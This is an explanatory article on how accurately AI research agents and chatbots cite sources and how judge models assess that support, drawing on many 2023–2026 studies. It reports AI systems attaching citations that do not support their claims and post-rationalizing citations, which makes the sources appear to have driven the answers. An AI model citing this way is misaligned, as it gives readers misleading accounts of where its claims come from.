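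An earlier round of the medical study covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. According to Stanford HAI, four of the five invented a significant proportion of their sources. A link check would have been more useful for those four than for GPT-4o with search, which took its sources from the web.

The problem is older than deep research agents. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge answers from four early AI search engines. Citations fully supported about half of the sentences, and about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The second figure is the better comparison for Fact Check scores, since both measure individual citations. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on Fact Check in 2026, but the two studies used different questions and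 rules, so this is weak evidence that nothing has improved.

### Does more searching make the citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether agents cite more accurately when they search more. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seven limits on tool calls (actions such as running a search or opening a page).

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: link works | GPT-5.4: claim supported | Claude Opus 4.6: link works | Claude Opus 4.6: claim supported |
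|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 98.5% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 100.0% | 35.5% | 100.0% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's average drop of "approximately 42%" is also in percentage points. The rates of working links and on-topic sources stayed above 92% throughout. At the highest limit, a link check would have caught about 1% of GPT-5.4's failures and none of Claude's.

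The decline was uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 21 between 100 and 150. Claude's rate hardly changed after 50 calls. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model starts to confuse its sources when it has read many of them. That is plausible, but the limit on calls also affects what kind of report an agent can write. After two calls, it has few sources and perhaps only a few simple claims to make, while after 150 it may write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

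The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and some may have been tiny. The support rates at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 supported) and 5 for Claude (4 supported). GPT-5.4's rate at 150 calls requires at least 120 citations, so its decline would be hard to attribute to chance even with the smallest possible samples. With samples that small, Claude's decline could be due to chance.

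The results also fit poorly with the main comparison, where GPT-5.4's support rate of 47.7% was higher than its rate at any limit of 10 or more calls, and Claude Opus 4.6's 54.2% was lower than its rate at all seven limits. The experiment is good evidence that links can keep working while support falls sharply, but weaker evidence about how many searches an agent should make.

### Where the citation goes wrong

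Extra research might hurt partly because many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, checking sampled sentences from each agent against the material that agent had received.

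Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in between 1% and 15% of their sentences. In a system called AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the researcher made them in 71%. A mistake could be a claim without support in the agent's material, a missing or incomplete citation, or the use of a note that had no citation.

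Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports to their origin. The orchestrator had introduced 84.7% of them. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. In most cases, then, the orchestrator had the information but did not attribute it correctly. The tracing relies on a judge model, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

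The share of claims supported by their citations rose five percentage points when the orchestrator was told to avoid uncited information and given original excerpts instead of rewritten notes. Neither change would have helped if the errors had come mainly from pages that later changed or disappeared.

Numbers are easily misattributed in the same way. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by comparing them with the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run.

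A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Searching a cited web page for a number has the same weakness, although the setting is different.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Judges have found the same kind of error in court filings. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

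In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe a 2025 brief from Pennsylvania in which a lawyer wrote that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation leads to a real case, but the opinion doesn't address how a complaint must identify the defamatory words. In their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that a database lookup can find non-existent cases and mismatched names. Finding a misrepresented case requires the text of the opinion.

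Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example of invented cases, lists ten fabrications. It also lists one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law, which could not be found just by checking that the cited cases exist.

The database probably misses many filings in which misrepresentation was the only problem. Of 50 entries from 9 to 23 January 2026, 17 record a misrepresented source, and 16 of those also record a fabricated one. The exception is *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal in which a lawyer's filing contained false quotations, a misrepresented case and an overturned one. An invented case is strong evidence that someone used AI carelessly, and it gives the court a reason to examine the other citations. Lawyers also misread real cases without using AI, so a court that finds only a misreading may not suspect AI use.

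The 42% is a share of court cases rather than citations, and it covers only cases in which a court noticed a problem, so it can't be read as the share of AI citation errors that are misrepresentations. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also cautions that Charlotin has not publicly documented how he collects the data.

Controlled tests of legal citations often do not check whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a real case as correct even if it did not support the claim. The share of invented or mismatched cases fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

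Demir's own experiment, which used models available in October 2026, shows how such citations can arise. Each model read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's ruling removed, and had to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct description on the list with one from another case. The list also included the option that none was right.

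Claude Haiku 5.5 nevertheless chose a wrong description in 81% of those items, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 38%. When the correct description was on the list, the three models chose "none" less than 5% of the time. These are fairly cheap models, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning setting above none, so stronger settings might produce better results. A multiple-choice test also differs from writing a brief, but an agent that has searched for support and found only a related case faces a similar choice. If it cites that case, the link will work even though the case doesn't support the claim.

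## How is support judged automatically, and how reliable are the judges?

The support rates for deep research agents came from judge models, so they depend on how well those models judge and what text they are given. A typical support check splits the text into claims, restores any context a claim has lost, decides which citations belong to it, finds the relevant passage in the source, and has a model judge whether that passage supports the claim. A mistake at any step can lead the check to reject a good citation or accept a bad one.

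### Preparing a claim for the judge

Suppose the AI report on the heart medicine says, "The agency reviewed a trial of the drug. It cut hospital admissions by 30% and caused few side effects," and links to the agency page after the second sentence.

That sentence makes two claims. If the program checks them together and the page covers only admissions, the whole sentence fails. Splitting the sentence shows which claim lacks support. But a program can split too much. It might split "the drug cut admissions by 30% in patients over 75" into "the drug cut admissions by 30%" and "the patients were over 75". A page that supported the original sentence would not support the first of these.

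Testing the judge alone doesn't reveal such mistakes. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits legal answers claim by claim. The paper compares the system's verdicts with those of two law-trained annotators, but they labelled claims that the system had already separated out, so they could not notice any it had dropped.

Next, the program has to replace "it" with the name of the drug. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) show how often claims need this kind of repair. They collected examples from 14 public datasets for testing judges and had a language model read each statement on its own. They discarded about 42% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify without context. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify "this".

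In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the instructions let the judge use the user's question to work out which patients a claim is about, but never as evidence. If the user asked about patients over 75, the answer doesn't have to repeat their age in every sentence.

Removing the attribution from a claim before checking it can change the claim's meaning. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a tool for checking scientific citations that removes authors' names before judging. It would shorten "Smith et al. found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" to the part about exercise. This makes the claim easier to compare with a source, but the same treatment would turn "the manufacturer reported a 30% fall in admissions" into a statement that admissions fell. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) keeps the attribution.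 If a claim contains words such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the source establishes who made the statement and when.

The program then has to match citations to claims. Onweller and colleagues counted a link as a citation for all the preceding sentences that had none. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, gives the judge every link in the paragraph or table row. The judge first uses the links' placement to identify which ones belong to the claim. For the passage about the heart medicine, it could determine whether the agency link was meant to cover side effects.

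Finally, the judge needs the right part of the source. Haan's tool cuts a document into pieces of 512 characters. It retrieves 15 pieces with a similar meaning to the claim and 15 that share its words, then passes the best three, at most about 1,500 characters, to the judge. If the 30% is in one piece and a note limiting it to patients over 75 is in another, the judge may not receive the note.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, uses a model to read the whole page in overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words). A sentence counts as supported if any window supports it. This method finds evidence near the end of a long page, but the model cannot combine facts from two distant windows. A sentence supported by one window also still counts as supported when another window contains a qualification that limits the claim.

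### Entailment, citation recall and citation precision

Many automated judges check support by testing for textual entailment. They treat the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a person who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis was true. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Admissions fell by 30% in men and in women" entails "admissions fell by 30% in women", but the second statement doesn't entail the first.

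Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used an entailment model to calculate two scores.

- **Citation recall** applies to sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.
- **Citation precision** applies to citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.

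Each score is then averaged over the answer. Here are three sentences with four citations:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Do the sources together entail it? | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cut hospital admissions by 30%. | Agency page | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| It costs £400 a year, twice as much as the older treatment. | Price page for the drug (£400); price page for the older treatment (£200) | Yes | 1 | 1 and 1 |
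| Patients take it once a day. | Hospital leaflet that gives no dose | No | 0 | 0 |

The second sentence needs both price pages for full support, so neither citation is irrelevant. Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%.

Onweller and colleagues judged every claim-source pair separately. Under that method, only the agency page would pass, and the same text would have a support rate of 25%. Haan acknowledges that SemanticCite has the same problem.

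The precision rule has its own weakness, because adding a good source can lower the score. Suppose the second sentence also cites a newspaper article that gives both prices. Each price page now counts as irrelevant, because it doesn't entail the sentence alone and the article makes it unnecessary. Precision falls from 3/4 to 2/5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses citations that support part of a sentence. Their automatic scores matched human labels in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision.

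High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer, either. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing that passage. They also measured whether answers were fluent and correct, which showed that the copied answers were too long or incomplete.

### When a source supports only part of a claim

A yes-or-no entailment model cannot properly judge a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. Suppose the agency page adds that the trial took place in 2023 and counted only admissions for heart failure. A small change to a correct claim, such as a different year, would then leave part of it unsupported.

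| Change | Claim | What the page does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | In a 2023 trial, the drug cut the share of patients admitted for heart failure by 30%. | Nothing |
| Dropped qualifier | In a 2023 trial, the drug cut the share of patients admitted to hospital by 30%. | Admissions for other reasons |
| Different denominator | In 2023, the drug cut the share of all people with heart failure who were admitted for it by 30%. | People outside the trial, many of whom never took the drug |
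| Different date | In trials from 2023 to 2025, the drug cut the share of patients admitted for heart failure by 30%. | The last two years |

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews, gives a similar example. A reviewer writes that a method outperforms all alternatives, but the paper shows it outperforms most of them.

Studies that report only two outcomes treat partially supported claims in opposite ways. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts partial support as support. The judge in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) must answer "not supported" if any important part of the claim is missing from the evidence, wrongly dated or too broad. If 50 of 100 claims have full support, 30 have partial support and 20 have none, the first rule gives a support rate of 80% and the second gives 50%.

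When a source only partly supports a claim, the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* records whether the claim overstates the source or adds something the source doesn't mention. This distinction is useful because a writer can usually fix an overstatement by rewording it, but an addition needs another source or must be removed.

### Separating bad citations from missing evidence

"Unsupported" can also mean several things. A page may contradict the claim, or the program may have failed to retrieve it. CompareDR gives each checked citation one of five statuses, illustrated here with the fictional claim that the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%.

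| Status | Example | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page gives the 30% fall | Nothing |
| Partial | The page gives it only for patients over 75 | Narrow the claim |
| Contradicted | The page reports no change in admissions | Correct or remove the claim |
| Insufficient material | The program received a CAPTCHA | Obtain the page and check again |
| Not cited | The sentence has no citation | Find a source |

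Under the judge's instructions, a failed retrieval does not count as a contradiction. This rule would have prevented the false drift in Zhang's experiment. But the scheme has no separate status for a page that doesn't mention the claim even though the program read it in full. Such a page would presumably count as insufficient material, as the CAPTCHA would, although only the page that omits the claim is evidence of a bad citation.

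CompareDR judges whether a claim is true separately from whether the citation supports it. For this second verdict, the judge uses the first four statuses and may consult other sources, but may not use those sources to improve the verdict on the citation.

In one case, a report by Google's deep research agent said that the spinning cone column, a machine for removing alcohol from wine, runs its two stages at 26–32°C and 35–45°C. It cited a study of a different technology, GoLo. The temperatures might be right, but a reader couldn't confirm them from that study. After the check, the report's score on an evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

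A judge may not follow its instructions, even if they are good. Wu and colleagues found that their system sometimes lowered a score because it couldn't open a source. A program can enforce some rules after the judge has answered. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* accepts "supported" only if the judge has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of at least 0.6, and reported that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". This check catches answers that contradict themselves, but it misses those based on a consistent misreading of the source.

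More categories also give the judge more ways to be wrong. GANDR has four categories: supported, partial, unsupported and miscited. The two annotators chose the same category for 88.5% of 148 claims. Where they agreed, the tool chose their category only 45.8% of the time.

The tool did better when Qian and colleagues treated the last three categories as a single warning. About 80% of its warnings were justified, and it caught 88% of the claims the annotators had faulted. But the 88% depends on the sample, which contained equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four categories, so the tool had passed only a quarter of them. The published results imply that the annotators faulted 11 of the 35 claims the tool had passed. If the tool passed 70 of every 100 claims in an ordinary text and made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch only about half of the faulty ones.

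### How often do judges agree with people?

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, shows how difficult the task was for older models. It combined seven human-labelled datasets and scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached about 80%. On ExpertQA, the collection of specialists' questions that Zhang later used, no judge exceeded 62%, and guessing would have scored about 50%.

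The team then examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's apparent errors. In about two thirds, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the model had received only an extract of the web page, while the annotators had seen the whole page.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found that missing text affected the judge's decisions. GPT-4o had to decide whether a paper was the right reference for a passage from a computer science article. It accepted 16–17% of the correct references when given only the paper's abstract, and 36–38% when given the full text. It never accepted a wrong reference. Choi and colleagues attribute the rejections of correct references to gaps in specialist knowledge and small differences in terminology.

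GPT-4o is now an old model, and the test treated the author's original reference as the correct answer, which isn't quite the same as showing that the reference supports the claim. CiteGuard's own agent, which could search papers and request neighbouring sentences, found the original reference 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. That result is about finding sources, so it doesn't show that the agent can judge support as well as a person.

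#### Errors in the answer key

Automatic judges sometimes disagree with human labels because the labels are wrong. After removing statements that lacked context, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 examples. They selected 344 in which a model had disagreed with the original label and other models had rated its reasoning convincing. Annotators then found that the label was wrong in 117 of these, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 68.

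More careful annotators wouldn't settle every case, because some examples are ambiguous. In one, the document gives a figure of 1000.3 and the statement rounds it to 1000. In another, a judge has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A document may also leave out a person's full name or use a word with two possible meanings.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7% to 85.4%. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth out of nine. However, the clean-up may have inflated the models' scores. The team did not recheck examples on which all the models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes that models and people shared remained. The annotators also read a model's reasoning before deciding.

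SemanticCite's best model matched the reference labels for 66% of citations in a test set of 112, but another model, GPT-4.1, had written those labels. The result therefore shows how well a small model imitated a larger one, not how often either judged the citations correctly.

#### Two judges with similar scores and opposite habits

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of judges for AI citations. It shares several authors with the Onweller study and uses the same method. The researchers created a long report on 25 subjects, planted errors in about 60% of its claims and had eight models judge 624 claim-source pairs. In one altered claim, a Taylor series is a finite sum. The cited textbook page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

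The eight models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 for identifying supported claims. The differences were too small to show which model was best, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Models with similar scores could also behave very differently. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published results.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
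| F1 for supported claims | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Good citations rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Bad citations accepted | about 14% | about 2% |
| Citations passed in a report where 75 of 100 are good | about 65 | about 40 |

If these error rates held for an ordinary report, changing the judge would move the report's support rate by 25 percentage points, even with the same citations. GPT-OSS-120B's main problem is rejecting good citations, which Leung and colleagues conclude is the main problem overall. But three of the eight judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, must have accepted more bad citations than they rejected good ones, because they passed more citations than are marked as good in the reference labels.

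To produce the reference labels, six models judged every pair, and a human reviewer then checked their decisions and settled the disagreements. Two of those six were also among the eight models tested, so the agreement rates may be too high. The test also used a single report with planted errors, which is not typical of what deep research agents write.

#### Are newer judges too strict?

Other recent studies also find that "unsupported" verdicts need checking. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked a judge's labels against the evidence. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. In GANDR, however, nearly a third of the claims the tool passed were faulty, so a "supported" verdict isn't always more reliable than an "unsupported" one.

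A newer model can be stricter without being more accurate. *EJAI* (2026), a November study, compared GPT-4o and the newer Astra as judges of answers about the environmental effects of data centres. Astra flagged 18 human-labelled claims that GPT-4o had passed, but both human raters had accepted 15 of them. Eleven of those 15 involved the same objection to a claim's scope, repeated across different versions of the answers. A single habit of a judge can therefore be counted as many separate errors.

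Strict AI judges sometimes detect problems that people miss. In *NewsBench* (2026), a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about which claims were valid.

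Agreement can be much higher. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, an AI judge and a legal expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For GANDR's four categories, also in law, kappa was 0.275. The two studies used different models, categories and texts, so the gap doesn't show which model is the better judge.

An automatic scorer that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers, including entailment models. None stayed close to the best on every dataset of AI answers, and the rankings reversed between some datasets. A general language model used as a judge avoided the worst failures, but it wasn't always the most accurate and cost about 100 times as much.

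### Correcting a total for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true share of unsupported claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It requires two measurements from a sample of claims that people have labelled:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags.
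- **Specificity** is the share of supported claims that the judge passes.

Flags come from two sources. The judge correctly flags some unsupported claims and wrongly flags some supported ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction:

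true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 40% of 1,000 claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. Correcting for its errors gives a true rate of (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or about 31%. Of the roughly 308 unsupported claims, the judge flags 262 and misses 46. It also wrongly flags 138 of the 692 supported claims. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify which 138 of the 400 flags are false alarms.

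*Does the Citation Matter?* applied the same correction to Google's AI Overviews. The judge rated 47.1% of the statements as supported (95% confidence interval 46.1% to 48.2%). The correction raised the estimate to 56.7% (45.3% to 68.6%). The new interval is about ten times as wide because the judge's error rates came from only 100 statements that people had checked. More human labels would narrow it, but running the judge on thousands more answers would hardly help.

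The formula divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Such a judge flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its flags contain no information about support. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the divisor is small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, a change of 3 percentage points in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

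The formula can even give a negative rate. If the judge with a specificity of 0.80 flagged only 15% of claims, the formula would give a true rate of about −8%, because that judge should flag 20% of claims even in a text with no unsupported ones. A negative result means that chance has distorted the figures or that the error rates don't apply to this text.

Often there is no such warning when the error rates are wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a judge on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, noting that this assumes constant error rates. That assumption may be a poor one for citations. Suppose an auditor measures a specificity of 0.80 on short news items, but the judge's specificity on long medical pages is only 0.65. If the judge flags 40% of the medical claims and its sensitivity is the same on both kinds of page,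 the true rate would be 10%, but the auditor would report 31%.

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between AI agents. One agent may mostly cite pages that state their findings in a sentence, while another cites pages that put them in tables. If the judge often misreads tables, it will reject more of the second agent's good citations. Applying the same correction for judge error to both agents would still make the second look worse than it is, so the auditor needs human labels for each agent's citations.

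## Can a supported citation still mislead?

Even a judge model that never made a mistake could check only whether a cited page supports a claim. It would accept the heart medicine manufacturer's product page as a source for the 30% figure, even if the reader wanted independent evidence. It also could not detect whether the AI system had read a less favorable page and left it out.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to measure part of this problem. Their dataset, CITETRACE, uses 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycles, with a preference for subjects where companies have something to sell. Ten models from five companies answered all 11,200 questions with web search in March and April 2026, producing about 1.27 million claim-source pairs.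 The team could retrieve and judge 761,495 of them.

Each pair received three scores from 1 to 5, based on labels from GPT-4o mini. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

| Score | What it compares | Example of a failure | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The claim and the text of the page | The page never makes the claim | 30.6% |
| Suitability | The page's subject and its type of publisher | A fitness app's blog on a medical subject | 27.1% |
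| Fit with the question | The page's purpose and what the user wanted | A sales page for a factual question | 5.1% |

The fidelity score measures whether a page supports a claim, but its threshold for passing is odd. A claim-page pair fails if the claim is missing from the page or belongs to a different context. It passes even if the page argues the opposite (a score of 3) or the claim exaggerates what the page says (a score of 4). Only 61.2% of the pairs had full support, so requiring full support would raise the failure rate to 38.8%. That is still lower than the rate for most of the deep research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested, though the tasks and rules were different.

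### Judging a source by its publisher

The suitability score comes from a fixed table of subjects and publisher types. On a medical subject, a government body or a research paper scores 5, a news article 3, a company 2, and a blog or forum 1. On programming, a forum scores 5, because sites such as Stack Overflow often have the working answer. Ten specialists in each subject rated the combinations independently and mostly agreed with the table.

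A table like this is easy to apply, but its scores don't reflect what is on the individual page. The fictional agency notice that only passed on a press release would score 5, and a careful blog post by a cardiologist would score 1. The scores also don't depend on the claim, so the manufacturer's website would score 2 even as a source for what the manufacturer reported.

Suitability failed for 38.3% of citations to medical, legal and financial pages, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. Part of this difference comes from the scoring table itself, because pages about shopping, everyday life or the workplace can't score below 3 and so can't fail.

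### GPT-5 and Claude Haiku fail in opposite ways

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity failures | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Suitability failures | 8.0% | 30.1% |
| Citations to official institutions | 41.8% | 12.8% |
| Citations to research papers | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| Citations to blogs and social media | 5.3% | 31.8% |

GPT-5 chose respectable sources but often cited them for claims that the judge couldn't find in them. Claude Haiku stayed close to its sources but relied much more on blogs. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, it repeated a sentence from a fitness app's blog almost word for word. That citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

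The paper's matching example for GPT-5 is less convincing. The model wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score, and a search of the page for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a death rate of 0.6%. Most readers would accept that arithmetic. If the judge often rejected such calculations, it would penalise a model for calculating from official statistics it cited.

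How the team extracted claims may also have widened the gap. For OpenAI's models, it took the last two sentences before each link, which could include a sentence that the link did not cover. For Anthropic's models, the paper lists a field called "cited_text" as the citation unit. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content, so it holds the source's words, not Claude's. If the team compared that text with the page, it was partly checking the page against its own words. The blood donation example is evidence against this, since at 157 characters it is slightly too long for the field. The paper doesn't make clear which text the team used. The suitability half of the contrast is more reliable because it depends only on which pages the models cited.

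Seo and colleagues also report that differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality between the ten models. But the paper's figures imply that the provider accounts for only about 7% of the variation in fidelity between individual citations, so which company made a model is a poor guide to whether a particular link is sound.

### Why one score misses so many failures

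In CITETRACE, most bad citations failed only one of the three scores, so any single score would miss many of them. About 22.2% of the pairs failed only on fidelity and 19.8% only on suitability, while 0.42% failed all three. If the failures were independent, the expected share failing all three would also be 0.42% (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051).

Even if the result for all three together matches what independence would predict, any two may still be related. The published shares imply that about 6.6% of pairs failed both fidelity and suitability, a little less than the 8.3% expected if these two failures were independent. This fits the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku.

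About 53% of the pairs failed at least one score. A fidelity check alone would have found 57% of those. Of the pairs that passed that check, about a third failed on suitability or on fit with the question. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one failure of some kind.

### Are these rates lower bounds?

Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58.3% of the 396,670 different links. Retrieval failed most often for forums and question sites (68% of links), followed by blogs and social media (55%). They argue that these sources are the most likely to be problematic, so they call the failure rates they report "conservative lower bounds".

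The argument that the measured failure rate is a lower bound is weaker than it seems for suitability. A forum page fails only if its subject is medicine, law or finance, which together made up about 35% of the judged citations. If the missing forum pages had the same mix of subjects, about 35% of them would fail, not far above the 27.1% for the pages the team could read. PDFs and office documents made up a quarter of the lost citations. The paper says the missing PDFs were mostly research and official documents, which can't fail under the table's rules, so leaving them out raises the measured failure rate. The paper acknowledges this effect but still lists it among its reasons for calling the rates lower bounds.

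The argument hardly applies to fidelity, because a claim can match a forum post as closely as it matches a government report. The two-sentence extracts could make failures look more common than they were, while the lenient treatment of contradictions made failures look less common.

A true lower bound on the failure rates must assume that every pair the team couldn't judge was sound. If the judge's labels are correct, that bound is 18% for fidelity and 16% for suitability. If every unjudged pair was bad, the rates would be 58% and 56%. The published rates of 30.6% and 27.1% are best read as estimates for pages that a program could retrieve.

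### Did the model use the page it cites?

All three CITETRACE scores leave out how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of a citation. It is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document actually influenced the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.)

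Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model may take its answer from a document that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cite that document. Or it may produce the answer from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The output is identical in both cases. The researchers call the second process post-rationalization.

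Researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited the ones it had supposedly used. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for the answer, so adding it shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage.

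When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was unrelated to the question, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness. That overstates the result, because the test measured how often the model cited the altered passage, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

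The 55% is especially hard to interpret because the model might have cited those passages again anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without planting. Passages already cited elsewhere in the answer kept a citation in 79–90% of cases after planting and 100% without it, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that planting caused the citations.

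Their better measure uses only passages that were previously uncited and counts only the citation for the sentence being tested. Passages with the planted words received that citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still available.

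A careful support check should reject the new citation, because four stray words don't state the claim. The original citation would pass, but the experiment suggests that the model may choose citations by matching words. The experiment doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have answered from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words were there.

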